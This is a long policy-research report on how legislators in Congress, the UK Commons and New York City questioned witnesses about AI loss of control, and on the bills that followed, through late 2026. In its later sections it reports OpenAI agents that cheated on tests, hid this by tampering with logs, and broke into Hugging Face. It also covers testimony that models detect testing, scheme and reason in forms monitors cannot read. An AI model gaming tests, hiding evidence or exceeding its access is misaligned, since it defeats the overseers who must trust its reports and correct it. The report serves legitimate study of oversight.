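Altman was talking about danger from a model that its developer was still building, before any customer or criminal could use it. Misuse seems unlikely to be the main worry at that stage, so he probably came closer to discussing loss of control here than in any of his remarks about jobs. By then Hawley had turned to Christina Montgomery of IBM for her view of the pause.

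In his opening statement at the September hearing, Dally called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction, not reality", arguing that people would always decide how much power to give to AI models. Brad Smith of Microsoft took a different view and wanted "safety breaks" on AI that runs power grids or water supplies, so that the threats people worry about would remain science fiction. Blumenthal did not ask either man about this difference in the last round, which he used for exports to China, cloud computing and jobs.

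Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor on the panel, gave Blumenthal another chance to follow up. Hartzog said that if these technologies were so dangerous, "we need to revisit the existential question again", presumably meaning whether to build them at all. Blumenthal went on to discuss how to keep Chinese customers from renting American computing power.

### Two requests for written answers

Moulton and Tokuda both ran out of time in June 2025 and asked for answers in writing. Their exchanges appear in the transcript that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party posted.

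Moulton wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, that would at least limit what other countries do with AI "at the extremes". About halfway through his turn, after talking about social media and state laws, he put the question to Mahnken first, asking which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken said the world was a long way from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop. When Moulton reminded him that time was short, "so if you don't have an answer", Mahnken replied, "I wish I did".

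Moulton then asked what the first steps should be. Mahnken suggested that the United States lead its allies toward a democratic approach. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had a more specific reply, naming three areas in which the United States needed to know what it wanted:

- the balance between nuclear powers, which AI could upset by inventing new missiles or missile defenses
- weapons that choose their own targets, for which the Pentagon had issued a directive in 2012
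- superintelligence, meaning systems that might be as far above people as people are above snails

Beall got to superintelligence last, when Moulton was already over time. Moulton thanked him and asked Clark to answer for the record. The next member, Dusty Johnson, turned to data centers overseas.

Tokuda spent about two-thirds of her turn on budget cuts at federal agencies and on whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use. She then turned to something "a bit existential", saying that people were still struggling to manage current AI systems, which were probably the simplest they would ever have to deal with, and that the AI race was also a race for control.

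By the time she reached her questions, she expected to need written answers. She asked whether the United States should worry that China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, and whether that could have global consequences even if the United States kept control of its own. Finally, she asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could give rise to an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

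In her last question, Tokuda asked whether there might be a third actor that neither the United States nor China controlled. Most members asked which of the two countries would win. If there were such an actor, beating China would not settle the matter, and the two governments might even share an interest.

John Moolenaar, the chairman, approved Tokuda's request for written answers. The next member, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, asked what the country most needed to do to win the race. A few minutes later Beall told Moran that his red line was a system that "could take control of its own destiny". This happened to partly answer Tokuda's question, but nobody connected the two.

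In the posted transcript, the words "The information follows" appear after Moulton's and Tokuda's requests, but no information comes after them. The witnesses may still have replied, because other documents are missing too. The transcript is blank where Mahnken's written statement belongs and at the end, where the other written questions that members had a week to send should appear. It seems to be a version from before anyone inserted the documents. Readers can only find out whether the answers exist from the committee's final print or the witnesses.

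Tokuda could have avoided the problem by asking her last question first. The members who moved on to other subjects didn't know the answers either, and a written reply could not have helped them that morning.

### What senators asked in writing

At three Senate hearings with published written replies, senators used written questions mostly for subjects other than loss of control. Written questions should suit that subject, because they have no five-minute limit, staff can help draft them, and the witness has time to think.

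The printed record of the May 2023 hearing lists nine sets of written questions and a reply to each. Blumenthal and Dick Durbin of Illinois sent questions to all three witnesses, John Kennedy of Louisiana to Altman and Marcus, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina to Altman. Tillis was not on the subcommittee and did not attend. Ten of the thirteen senators who attended sent no written questions.

Altman (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* on June 22, five weeks after the hearing. Kennedy, Tillis and Durbin had each asked him three numbered questions. None of the nine is a control question under the coding rule applied above to the June 2025 House hearing. Tillis asked only about copyright. Durbin asked about children's mental health, guardrails in general and liability. Blumenthal's first written question was about how to compensate people whose work AI companies use for training.

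Kennedy came closest to asking about loss of control. He asked for a list of the tests that OpenAI used to look for dangerous capabilities, and for a "specific list" of those a model had to pass before release. Altman answered the first request by enclosing the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks, and pointing to the relevant pages. The card describes tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, so Kennedy's question put evidence about loss of control into the Senate's record, although he didn't use that term.

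Altman gave no list in reply to the second question. He said that a safety board reviewed models much more capable than earlier ones, and that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as how often a model must refuse certain requests. At other times, he said, OpenAI used judgment and released a model once its understanding of the risks had "converged" and it considered its safeguards sufficient. One could infer that no fixed list existed, but Altman did not say so.

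Altman also gave Kennedy and Durbin the same several paragraphs, word for word. Kennedy had asked what Congress should consider in writing AI laws, and Durbin had asked which guardrails Altman supported. The reply does answer Durbin's question, since Altman supports registration, disclosure and licensing for the most capable future models. But he leaves open how to define those models, which a licensing law would have to do.

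Durbin's question on liability was a proper follow-up. He quoted Altman's testimony that harms from AI required "a new framework" and asked what should be in it. Altman proposed dividing responsibility among the AI company, the businesses that build on its models and the users, according to the choices each made. He argued that AI systems respond to "human-driven commands". His scheme works fairly well for misuse but less well for misalignment, since nobody had commanded OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. No one asked him about that kind of case.

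The record of the September 2023 hearing lists written replies from all three witnesses. Dally's take up one page, Smith's four and Hartzog's as many as 35. The table of contents names only one senator who sent questions, Hawley, who wrote to Smith. The government's text version of the record replaces these pages with a notice that the graphics are not available, so searching it can't show whether any senator asked about control in writing. The text version of the May 2023 record has the same gap, but Altman's replies are readable because the Judiciary Committee posted them separately.

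The May 2025 hearing is easier to check because the Senate Commerce Committee printed its record, including the written replies, in searchable type. Nine senators sent Altman 49 numbered questions. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD received 20, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave received 24. None of these 93 was a control question. Many were about electricity, water and cuts to research budgets. The questions to Smith, the fourth witness, were mostly about similar subjects.

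Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, came closest to asking about control. He quoted Altman's prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence, and cited research by Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, that found left-wing bias in AI systems' values. Wicker asked what should be done to prevent superhuman persuasion, whether Congress should ban it, and what OpenAI was doing about it.

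This question counts as bias rather than misalignment because Wicker presented the values as political bias, and the coding rule keeps the two separate. He did not ask whether a system might use its powers of persuasion for its own purposes. The question could still be read as one about misalignment, since developers presumably did not intend to give their systems those values.

Altman had two weeks to write his 2025 reply, which did not mention persuasion. He praised freedom and creativity, mentioned guardrails and said that OpenAI designed its models not to "have an agenda". He had told the Senate more about persuasion in 2023, when Ossoff pressed him in person and he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs as a reason to require a license.

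Some other questions he received make it possible to judge his written replies, because they asked for something definite:

| Senator and hearing | What the senator asked for | What Altman supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy (R), May 2023 | The tests OpenAI uses for dangerous capabilities | The GPT-4 system card, with page numbers |
| Kennedy (R), May 2023 | A list of tests a model must pass before release | A description of the review process |
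| Brian Schatz (D), May 2025 | Whether OpenAI still keeps its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration | A statement that it prioritizes safe development |
| Schatz (D), May 2025 | Whether it still keeps the safety commitments it made in Seoul in 2024 | Yes, with a link to a progress report |
| Edward Markey (D), May 2025 | The energy used to train GPT-4.1, in gigawatt-hours | A description of efforts to save energy |
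| Markey (D), May 2025 | What OpenAI is doing about false statements by its models | A statement that it has usage policies |

Two of the six replies supply what the senator asked for. The Seoul commitments matter most for control, because signatories pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, also asked whether OpenAI would keep the commitments after changing its corporate structure. Altman replied that the company would "continue to prioritize" safe development, but did not confirm that it would do so.

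Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Smith the same question about false statements. Smith described how Microsoft tests for answers that a model's sources don't support, and gave figures for how much one product had improved. The usage policies Altman cited govern what customers may do, and they can't stop a model from making things up. Both men had the same time to reply, so the written format doesn't explain the difference between their answers.

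Written questions sometimes got fuller answers than those asked at the hearing. At the hearing, Altman told Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, that the United States did not need standards from the government's standards institute, though they could help. Cantwell quoted this in a written question and asked how they could help. He replied that China had influenced the international rules for 5G phone networks and that the institute could help American companies in similar negotiations over AI. He also asked the institute to improve the science of measuring what models can do, and suggested standards for AI agents.

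Senators do follow up in writing, and they can do it well, but in these records they rarely did so on control of AI. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, raised the singularity with Altman at the May 2025 hearing. Afterwards he sent written questions to Su and Smith about data centers' electricity use, but none to Altman.

Absent members can take part by submitting written questions, so not every written question is a follow-up. Wicker, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin all wrote to Altman without being listed as present, as Tillis had in 2023.

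### When the replies appear

No one seems to have published figures on how often witnesses answer written questions. In these three Senate hearings, all ten witnesses answered them. For the May 2025 hearing, senators had a week to send questions and witnesses had two more weeks to reply.

Printing the record takes much longer than answering the questions. The record of the May 2023 hearing is dated 2024, at least seven months after the hearing. The record of the September 2023 hearing is dated 2025, at least fifteen months after it. By then the Congress that held the hearing had ended or was about to, and Blumenthal was losing the chairmanship because Republicans had won the Senate. The record of the May 2025 hearing was faster, with a typesetting date three and a half months after the hearing.

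A senator can read a written reply as soon as it reaches the committee, but reporters, rival experts and most of the public may have to wait until the record is printed. The delay matters because no other witness is there to point out that a written reply avoids the question, as Marcus did in the hearing. If Wicker noticed that Altman had ignored persuasion, he could write again or raise it at another hearing, but the printed record has no place for a second exchange.

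Replies can also be hard to find. The record of the May 2023 hearing runs to more than 1,480 pages, but the senators' and witnesses' remarks take up only the first 56. One report from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200 of the pages.

### What a hearing is for

Judging hearings by whether questions get answered is arguably a mistake, because getting answers is not their main purpose. Members also use hearings to show colleagues, companies and voters what they care about, and to put statements on the record for later use. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park scored members' statements at House hearings for grandstanding and found more of it among members with less power over legislation. Tokuda, a Democrat in a Republican House, could expect little from a bill of her own. By asking about loss of control, she still showed her colleagues that someone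 on the committee took it seriously, whether or not she got a reply.

Members can also follow up in private. Blumenthal's remark to Altman in May 2023 shows that they had already discussed the dangers of more capable systems. In June 2025 Clark offered Moran a private conversation about electricity. A senator who drops a subject in public may already have had an answer, so dropping it is weak evidence of a lack of interest. But the public and other members are still left without the answer.

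Blumenthal described his own hearings in September 2023 as a means to legislation and said that the way to build a coalition was to give his colleagues the information they needed. He ended by saying that he could go through the proposals he and Hawley had drafted and tie them to "specific comments" by Altman and other witnesses. Counting questions would miss this kind of follow-up.

Signaling is a good reason to ask questions that nobody answers, but building a record is a weaker one, because a record needs the answers. If Clark never replied to Moulton, or the panel never replied to Tokuda, later readers will learn what the two members worried about but not what the experts would have told them.

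Members can also overlook the answers they did get. When Blumenthal opened the September hearing, he told the new witnesses that he had asked Altman about his greatest fear. He repeated his own, "I said my nightmare is the massive unemployment that could be created", but did not mention Altman's answer.

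## Bills and further hearings that came after

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023. At a hearing four days later, Blumenthal spoke of tying their proposals to witnesses' comments. Much of the framework followed earlier testimony. Sam Altman had suggested a licensing agency in May, and in July Dario Amodei had asked for safety tests before release. The framework called for an independent body to license and audit developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a license, a company would have to test its models before release and report incidents.

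The framework had almost nothing on loss of control. In July, Blumenthal had used "safety brakes" to mean a way to shut AI systems down. In the framework, the term meant that a company using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. That would help someone denied a loan by an AI system, but it would not shut the system down. The two senators do not seem to have turned the whole framework into a bill.

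### The evaluation bill and the AGI Safety Act

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that does deal with loss of control. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who design or run it.

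The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system disobeys its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that nobody intended, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. The definition covers misalignment as well as loss of control, and it is broad enough to include a chatbot that answers in French when its operator told it to use English.

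The breadth matters less than it might, because the bill doesn't punish companies for incidents. It would fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or to hand over what the department requests, which can include the model itself. A company that cooperates may release its model regardless of the test results. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

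The bill's text cites no witness. The closest match in testimony is probably Mark Beall's request to a House committee three months earlier for a classified program to measure AI's risks, since the bill also calls for classified tests. The bill's references to scheming also resemble William Saunders's 2024 testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee that AI systems might hide their misbehavior until release. The senators may not have gotten either idea from a witness, since AI researchers were writing about both subjects outside Congress.

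The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. It had moved no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act got less far, and he does not seem to have introduced it under that name. In his opening statement at the June 2025 House hearing, he said the bill would require general AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He had prepared it before the witnesses spoke, so it can't have drawn on their spoken testimony. A working version would have needed to define whose values count and how to test for them. Samuel Hammond called that problem unsolved when Eric Burlison asked about it that September.

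### The April 2026 roundtable

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Roundtables are less formal than hearings, and committees generally don't have to print transcripts of them, so the evidence here is a news account reproduced in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because it could break into computer systems, and many members were worried about it.

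James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about AI in the war with Iran. Burlison, the Missouri Republican, had quoted I. J. Good on self-improving machines seven months earlier. This time he said one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and he asked how districts could attract AI firms.

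Two remarks were about control. In one, John McGuire of Virginia feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because the model judged it immoral. This is an unusual worry about control because the danger comes from too much moral restraint. Such a refusal would also be misalignment if the developer had not intended it.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A witness could answer no, as with Neal Dunn's question about whether to worry. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall warned that the country could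 lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns.

Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place, and imagined the house on fire in ten years.

### What OpenAI's agents did

Three months later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Chris Painter of METR gave Congress the fullest description in September. As Liu reported, Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

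The agents were trying to cheat on the tests. They then spent days hiding this, partly by trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Daniel Kokotajlo later said OpenAI took days to find out.

According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew that the break-in was outside their assigned tasks, and they had apparently had some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. The incident was both a case of misalignment and a brief loss of control, since OpenAI could not stop something it didn't know about. OpenAI probably could have stopped the agents once it knew, which is an important difference from the scenarios that Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell described in 2023.

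### A kill switch and a ban

On July 23, days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the department considers too dangerous, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Companies would have to report serious incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders.

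This bill has a stronger link to a hearing than most. Russell had proposed a kill switch to the Senate in 2023, and in June 2025 Moran had adopted Beall's red line, AI that can build its own successors. Beall endorsed the Kill Switch Act, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". But the bill, as reported, doesn't contain the red line, so a company could automate all its research if it could still switch the models off.

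Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to stop the most powerful AI systems before anyone built them, and he based his case on statements made outside hearings. In March 2026 he drafted a bill on data centers that quoted open letters by AI researchers. On August 10 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, citing recent cases in which models went rogue and reminding the companies that they had said they would pause if their systems became too risky to control. Axios reported the letter in *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

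Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, a week after Sanders's private briefing for senators. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before deploying them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

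Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would therefore forbid general AI, which OpenAI was founded to build. News reports described the ban more narrowly, as covering AI that exceeds human ability. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence is much narrower than the one in the summary because it also requires a system to be able to act on its own for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

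The ban also covers "precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to deceive people or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, this could include existing models, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so the final wording would need to distinguish models that can mislead someone from those dangerous enough to ban.

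Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and it was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans. That week Sanders asked a reporter whether anyone really wanted a superintelligence that could act independently of people.

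### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee used OpenAI's break-in as the main example at its September 30 hearing. Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos, and Kokotajlo testified under oath. Three of the five worked on how AI systems might act in ways no one intended, a larger share than at any hearing since Bengio and Russell testified.

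Kokotajlo told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that they would automate that research by the end of 2028. He said people would then go from managing AI systems to something like sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what was happening.

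He gave three reasons why misalignment was becoming harder to notice:

- AI systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to read much of a model's reasoning as it works, and this is becoming less reliable.
- The systems are becoming better than people at hacking, so they may be able to destroy evidence of their own misbehavior.

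He recommended more transparency, saying there had been several rogue swarms but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, for six days. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating research. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to, for example, 10 percent would slow the race and leave more for safety work and customers.

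Hobbhahn supported the point about testing. He said models were already knowingly deceiving people in pursuit of other goals, and he wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development. Gaudette returned to misuse. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers, though they were not using it to invent new methods. The attempt on the water utility in Monterrey failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

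The table sorts the eight senators whose remarks appear in Liu's account and in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Press accounts are selective, so a full transcript could add to the table.

| Senator | What the senator raised | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R) | Why developers shouldn't pay for damage their agents cause | Who pays |
| Andy Kim (D) | Incidents that companies never report; the weakness of voluntary commitments | Rules for companies |
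| Gary Peters (D) | Whether slowing down would give China an advantage | China |
| Joni Ernst (R) | Continuing to innovate while improving safeguards | China |
| Rick Scott (R) | The intentions of the Chinese Communist Party | China |
| Ashley Moody (R) | Fraud, harm to children, incident reporting | Rules for companies |
| Ruben Gallego (D) | Whether China would tolerate rogue agents; AI reasoning that people can't read | China, then the systems themselves |
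| Blumenthal (D) | Support for the evaluation bill | Rules for companies |

Only Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, is on record as pressing a witness about how the systems behave. He asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn said "minus 12 months," since researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor such a system, and Hobbhahn said there was no reliable solution yet. He thought training other models to translate would be brittle.

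These were probably the best questions about control in the hearings since 2016. They were short, technical and factual, and the second followed up on the answer to the first.

Gallego also challenged the argument about China. Peters, a Democrat, had said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Ernst had said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gallego asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Beijing does have strong reasons to keep agents under control at home, but it could do that and still race to build more capable ones, which was Ernst's concern. Kokotajlo answered this concern by saying that slowing American research would also slow China's.

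### Who pays

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted companies to be liable. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, comparing AI agents to any other recklessly made product. He was also angry that AI companies wanted to be exempt from antitrust law and to write their own regulation. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hawley was unsure that AI would cause human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents.

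Ohm said the law is unclear because hacking laws generally require prosecutors to prove that someone intended the crime, and nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Ordinary negligence and product liability law might apply, but courts would take a long time to settle how. He recommended that Congress let victims sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. He also wanted strict liability for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if it took reasonable care.

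Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day, as reported by Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would make companies and users criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the test for developers. They would be liable if they had failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was able to hack. (The report gets Hobbhahn's answer to Gallego wrong, so its account of the bill may not be exact either.)

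That test is weaker than Hawley's slogan, since a developer that took reasonable precautions would not have to pay for damage its agent caused. It still addresses Ohm's problem, because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in.

Liability can also affect how systems behave, because companies that expect to pay for damage will spend more to prevent it. That works well for hacked websites, but less well for the danger Kokotajlo described, where the damage may exceed what any company could pay and a court may be unable to collect. Under the rule used to code the June 2025 House hearing, Hawley's questions would count as control questions, since they began with agents that had escaped control. But he was asking what should happen after the damage, and Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had come to talk about how to prevent it.

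The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a lawsuit asking a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The group did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### New York City asks for a number

Five days after the Senate hearing, all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as a single committee to question AI companies. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared, and none could put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). The council had subpoenaed SpaceXAI, a step Hawley had not taken with Altman, but the company stayed away. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over it.

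Three former researchers gave more specific testimony. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Turner and the third researcher, Kokotajlo, testified under subpoena.

The companies' answer may have been honest. Nobody has a tested method for calculating such a probability, and Russell had rejected a similar question from Chuck Schumer in 2023. Coxon's and Turner's figures are personal judgments. But the companies have promised to stop if risks pass limits they set themselves. Those limits mostly concern abilities a company can test for, such as helping someone make a virus, so a company can apply them without knowing the odds of catastrophe. Without those odds, though, it can't tell a city council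 how safe the limits are.

The council was considering ten bills on AI in the city.

### The bills on the table in December 2026

Members of Congress produced more bills in the fall. The table lists the main ones besides Sanders's ban and the evaluation bill. None had become law by early December.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do about systems out of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require companies to be able to shut models down when the government orders it |
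| Stop Rogue AI Act (September) | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have the government's standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using agents safely |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October) | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Make developers and users liable for agents' hacking |
| CLAIM Act (October) | Lori Trahan (D) | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (December) | Trahan (D) | Have independent organizations check models; let the government block dangerous ones |
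| MONITOR Act (December) | Adam Schiff (D) | Require approval before the release of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies; allow limits on how fast models improve |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three December bills and the first to deal directly with AI that improves itself. The act would let the government require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their research, and so in effect ban full automation. This comes close to the red line Beall gave Moran 18 months earlier. But most of the act's provisions would take effect only after another 18 months, and Kokotajlo gives even odds that research will be automated by the end of 2028.

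Schiff's bill brings back the licensing in Hawley and Blumenthal's framework.

### Did incidents do what testimony had not?

The timing suggests that recent incidents helped senators press for the evaluation bill. It had been stuck in committee for almost a year when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they argued that recent hacks by agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm agents could do. The letter is direct evidence that the two senators found the incidents useful, though both had been convinced long before.

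A rival explanation is Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within days Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace. Dozens of members of Congress demanded action that week, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Cruz, who had called industry support for guidance on testing "foolish" the year before, was negotiating a safety bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

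Insiders Helen Toner and Saunders had already warned senators in 2024, but little came of it. Members reacted more strongly in 2026. By then agents had actually hidden their misbehavior, current staff and chief executives agreed with the warning, and an election was eight weeks away. Any of these could explain the stronger reaction, but they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The break-in may also have influenced members partly by making them take Coxon's warning more seriously.

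Some of the work also began before the incident. Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft on model safety and jobs on June 4. The text of the first FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, too soon after OpenAI's disclosure for it to have been written from scratch.

The incidents seem to have done more to help members who were already worried than to change the minds of others. Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu, Moran, Beyer and Obernolte had all been interested in advanced AI before July. At the hearing about the break-in, Ernst and Scott still talked mostly about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session would mean losing the race to China. One senior House Democrat who would not be named said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

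Testimony may have mattered more for what the bills contain. Witnesses had raised licensing, kill switches, classified testing and a limit on automated research before they appeared in any of these bills. Hobbhahn asked for evaluators inside companies nine weeks before the SAFE AI Act proposed them. But people outside Congress were also discussing all these ideas, and staff who write bills talk to experts who never testify.

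Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress. Gallego and Lieu have proposed a select committee on AI, which would give members a regular place to ask about it. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one.

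## What other parliaments ask

British legislators asked about *Terminator* before American ones did. A House of Commons committee began hearing evidence on robotics and AI on May 24, 2016, six months before Ted Cruz first asked witnesses about Skynet. Half of the members present asked whether people could control such systems. British questions are easier to trace than those in Congress because a select committee's inquiry ends with a report and a government reply.

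### The Commons inquiry of 2016

Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair of the Science and Technology Committee, opened the first session with Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". She contrasted this with the view that general AI was decades away, and asked what was realistic (Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2016). Nick Jennings, speaking for a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, said general AI was "an extremely long way away".

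Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked whether the public feared an entity "that we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired the country's research funding councils, answered that driverless cars in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. Dowd then raised the problem of misalignment, without using the word, by asking how anyone could ensure that a system that learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recommended testing systems and retraining them when they failed. Dowd pointed out that even ordinary software is rarely released without faults, and Jennings admitted that nobody really knew how to verify adaptive systems in general.

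Graham Stringer, also Labour, apologized for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI might get out of control as in the film, "and, if not, why not?" Neal Dunn ended his question about blackmail with almost the same words in 2025. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics center at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said too much science fiction would distract from jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime.

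Stringer persisted, saying it might happen in the more distant future, and Nelson replied that the future was hard to predict. "But you're not ruling it out", said Stringer. Nelson said that good regulation would head off those scenarios. Nelson's answer gave no reason to think people could control such a system, but Stringer had at least established that the panel would not rule the danger out. By contrast, when a witness told Cruz "Hopefully never" in 2017, Cruz called it the right answer.

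Blackwood put her opening question to the second panel's Owen Cotton-Barratt too. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied risks to humanity's future. He said that in surveys of AI researchers, the average expert gave about a 50 percent chance of human-level AI in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. Greg Brockman gave the Senate a much wider range that November, ten to a hundred years.

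Blackwood asked whether it was too early to research how to check that a learning system "has not learned to do something different". Cotton-Barratt said the main problem was that too few people were doing this research. He said it would be too early for most technologies, but AI might change so much that people should plan ahead for more powerful systems. He answered a question about machines in medicine with "It could", and gave a longer answer after Stringer called this "a political answer".

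Chris Green, a Conservative, said that people would one day want "a value alignment" between AI systems and their own morals, and asked how to design it. Six months later, Eric Horvitz raised alignment in the first Senate hearing on AI. Green may have taken the phrase from a joint written submission that Cotton-Barratt's institute and three other groups had filed before the session.

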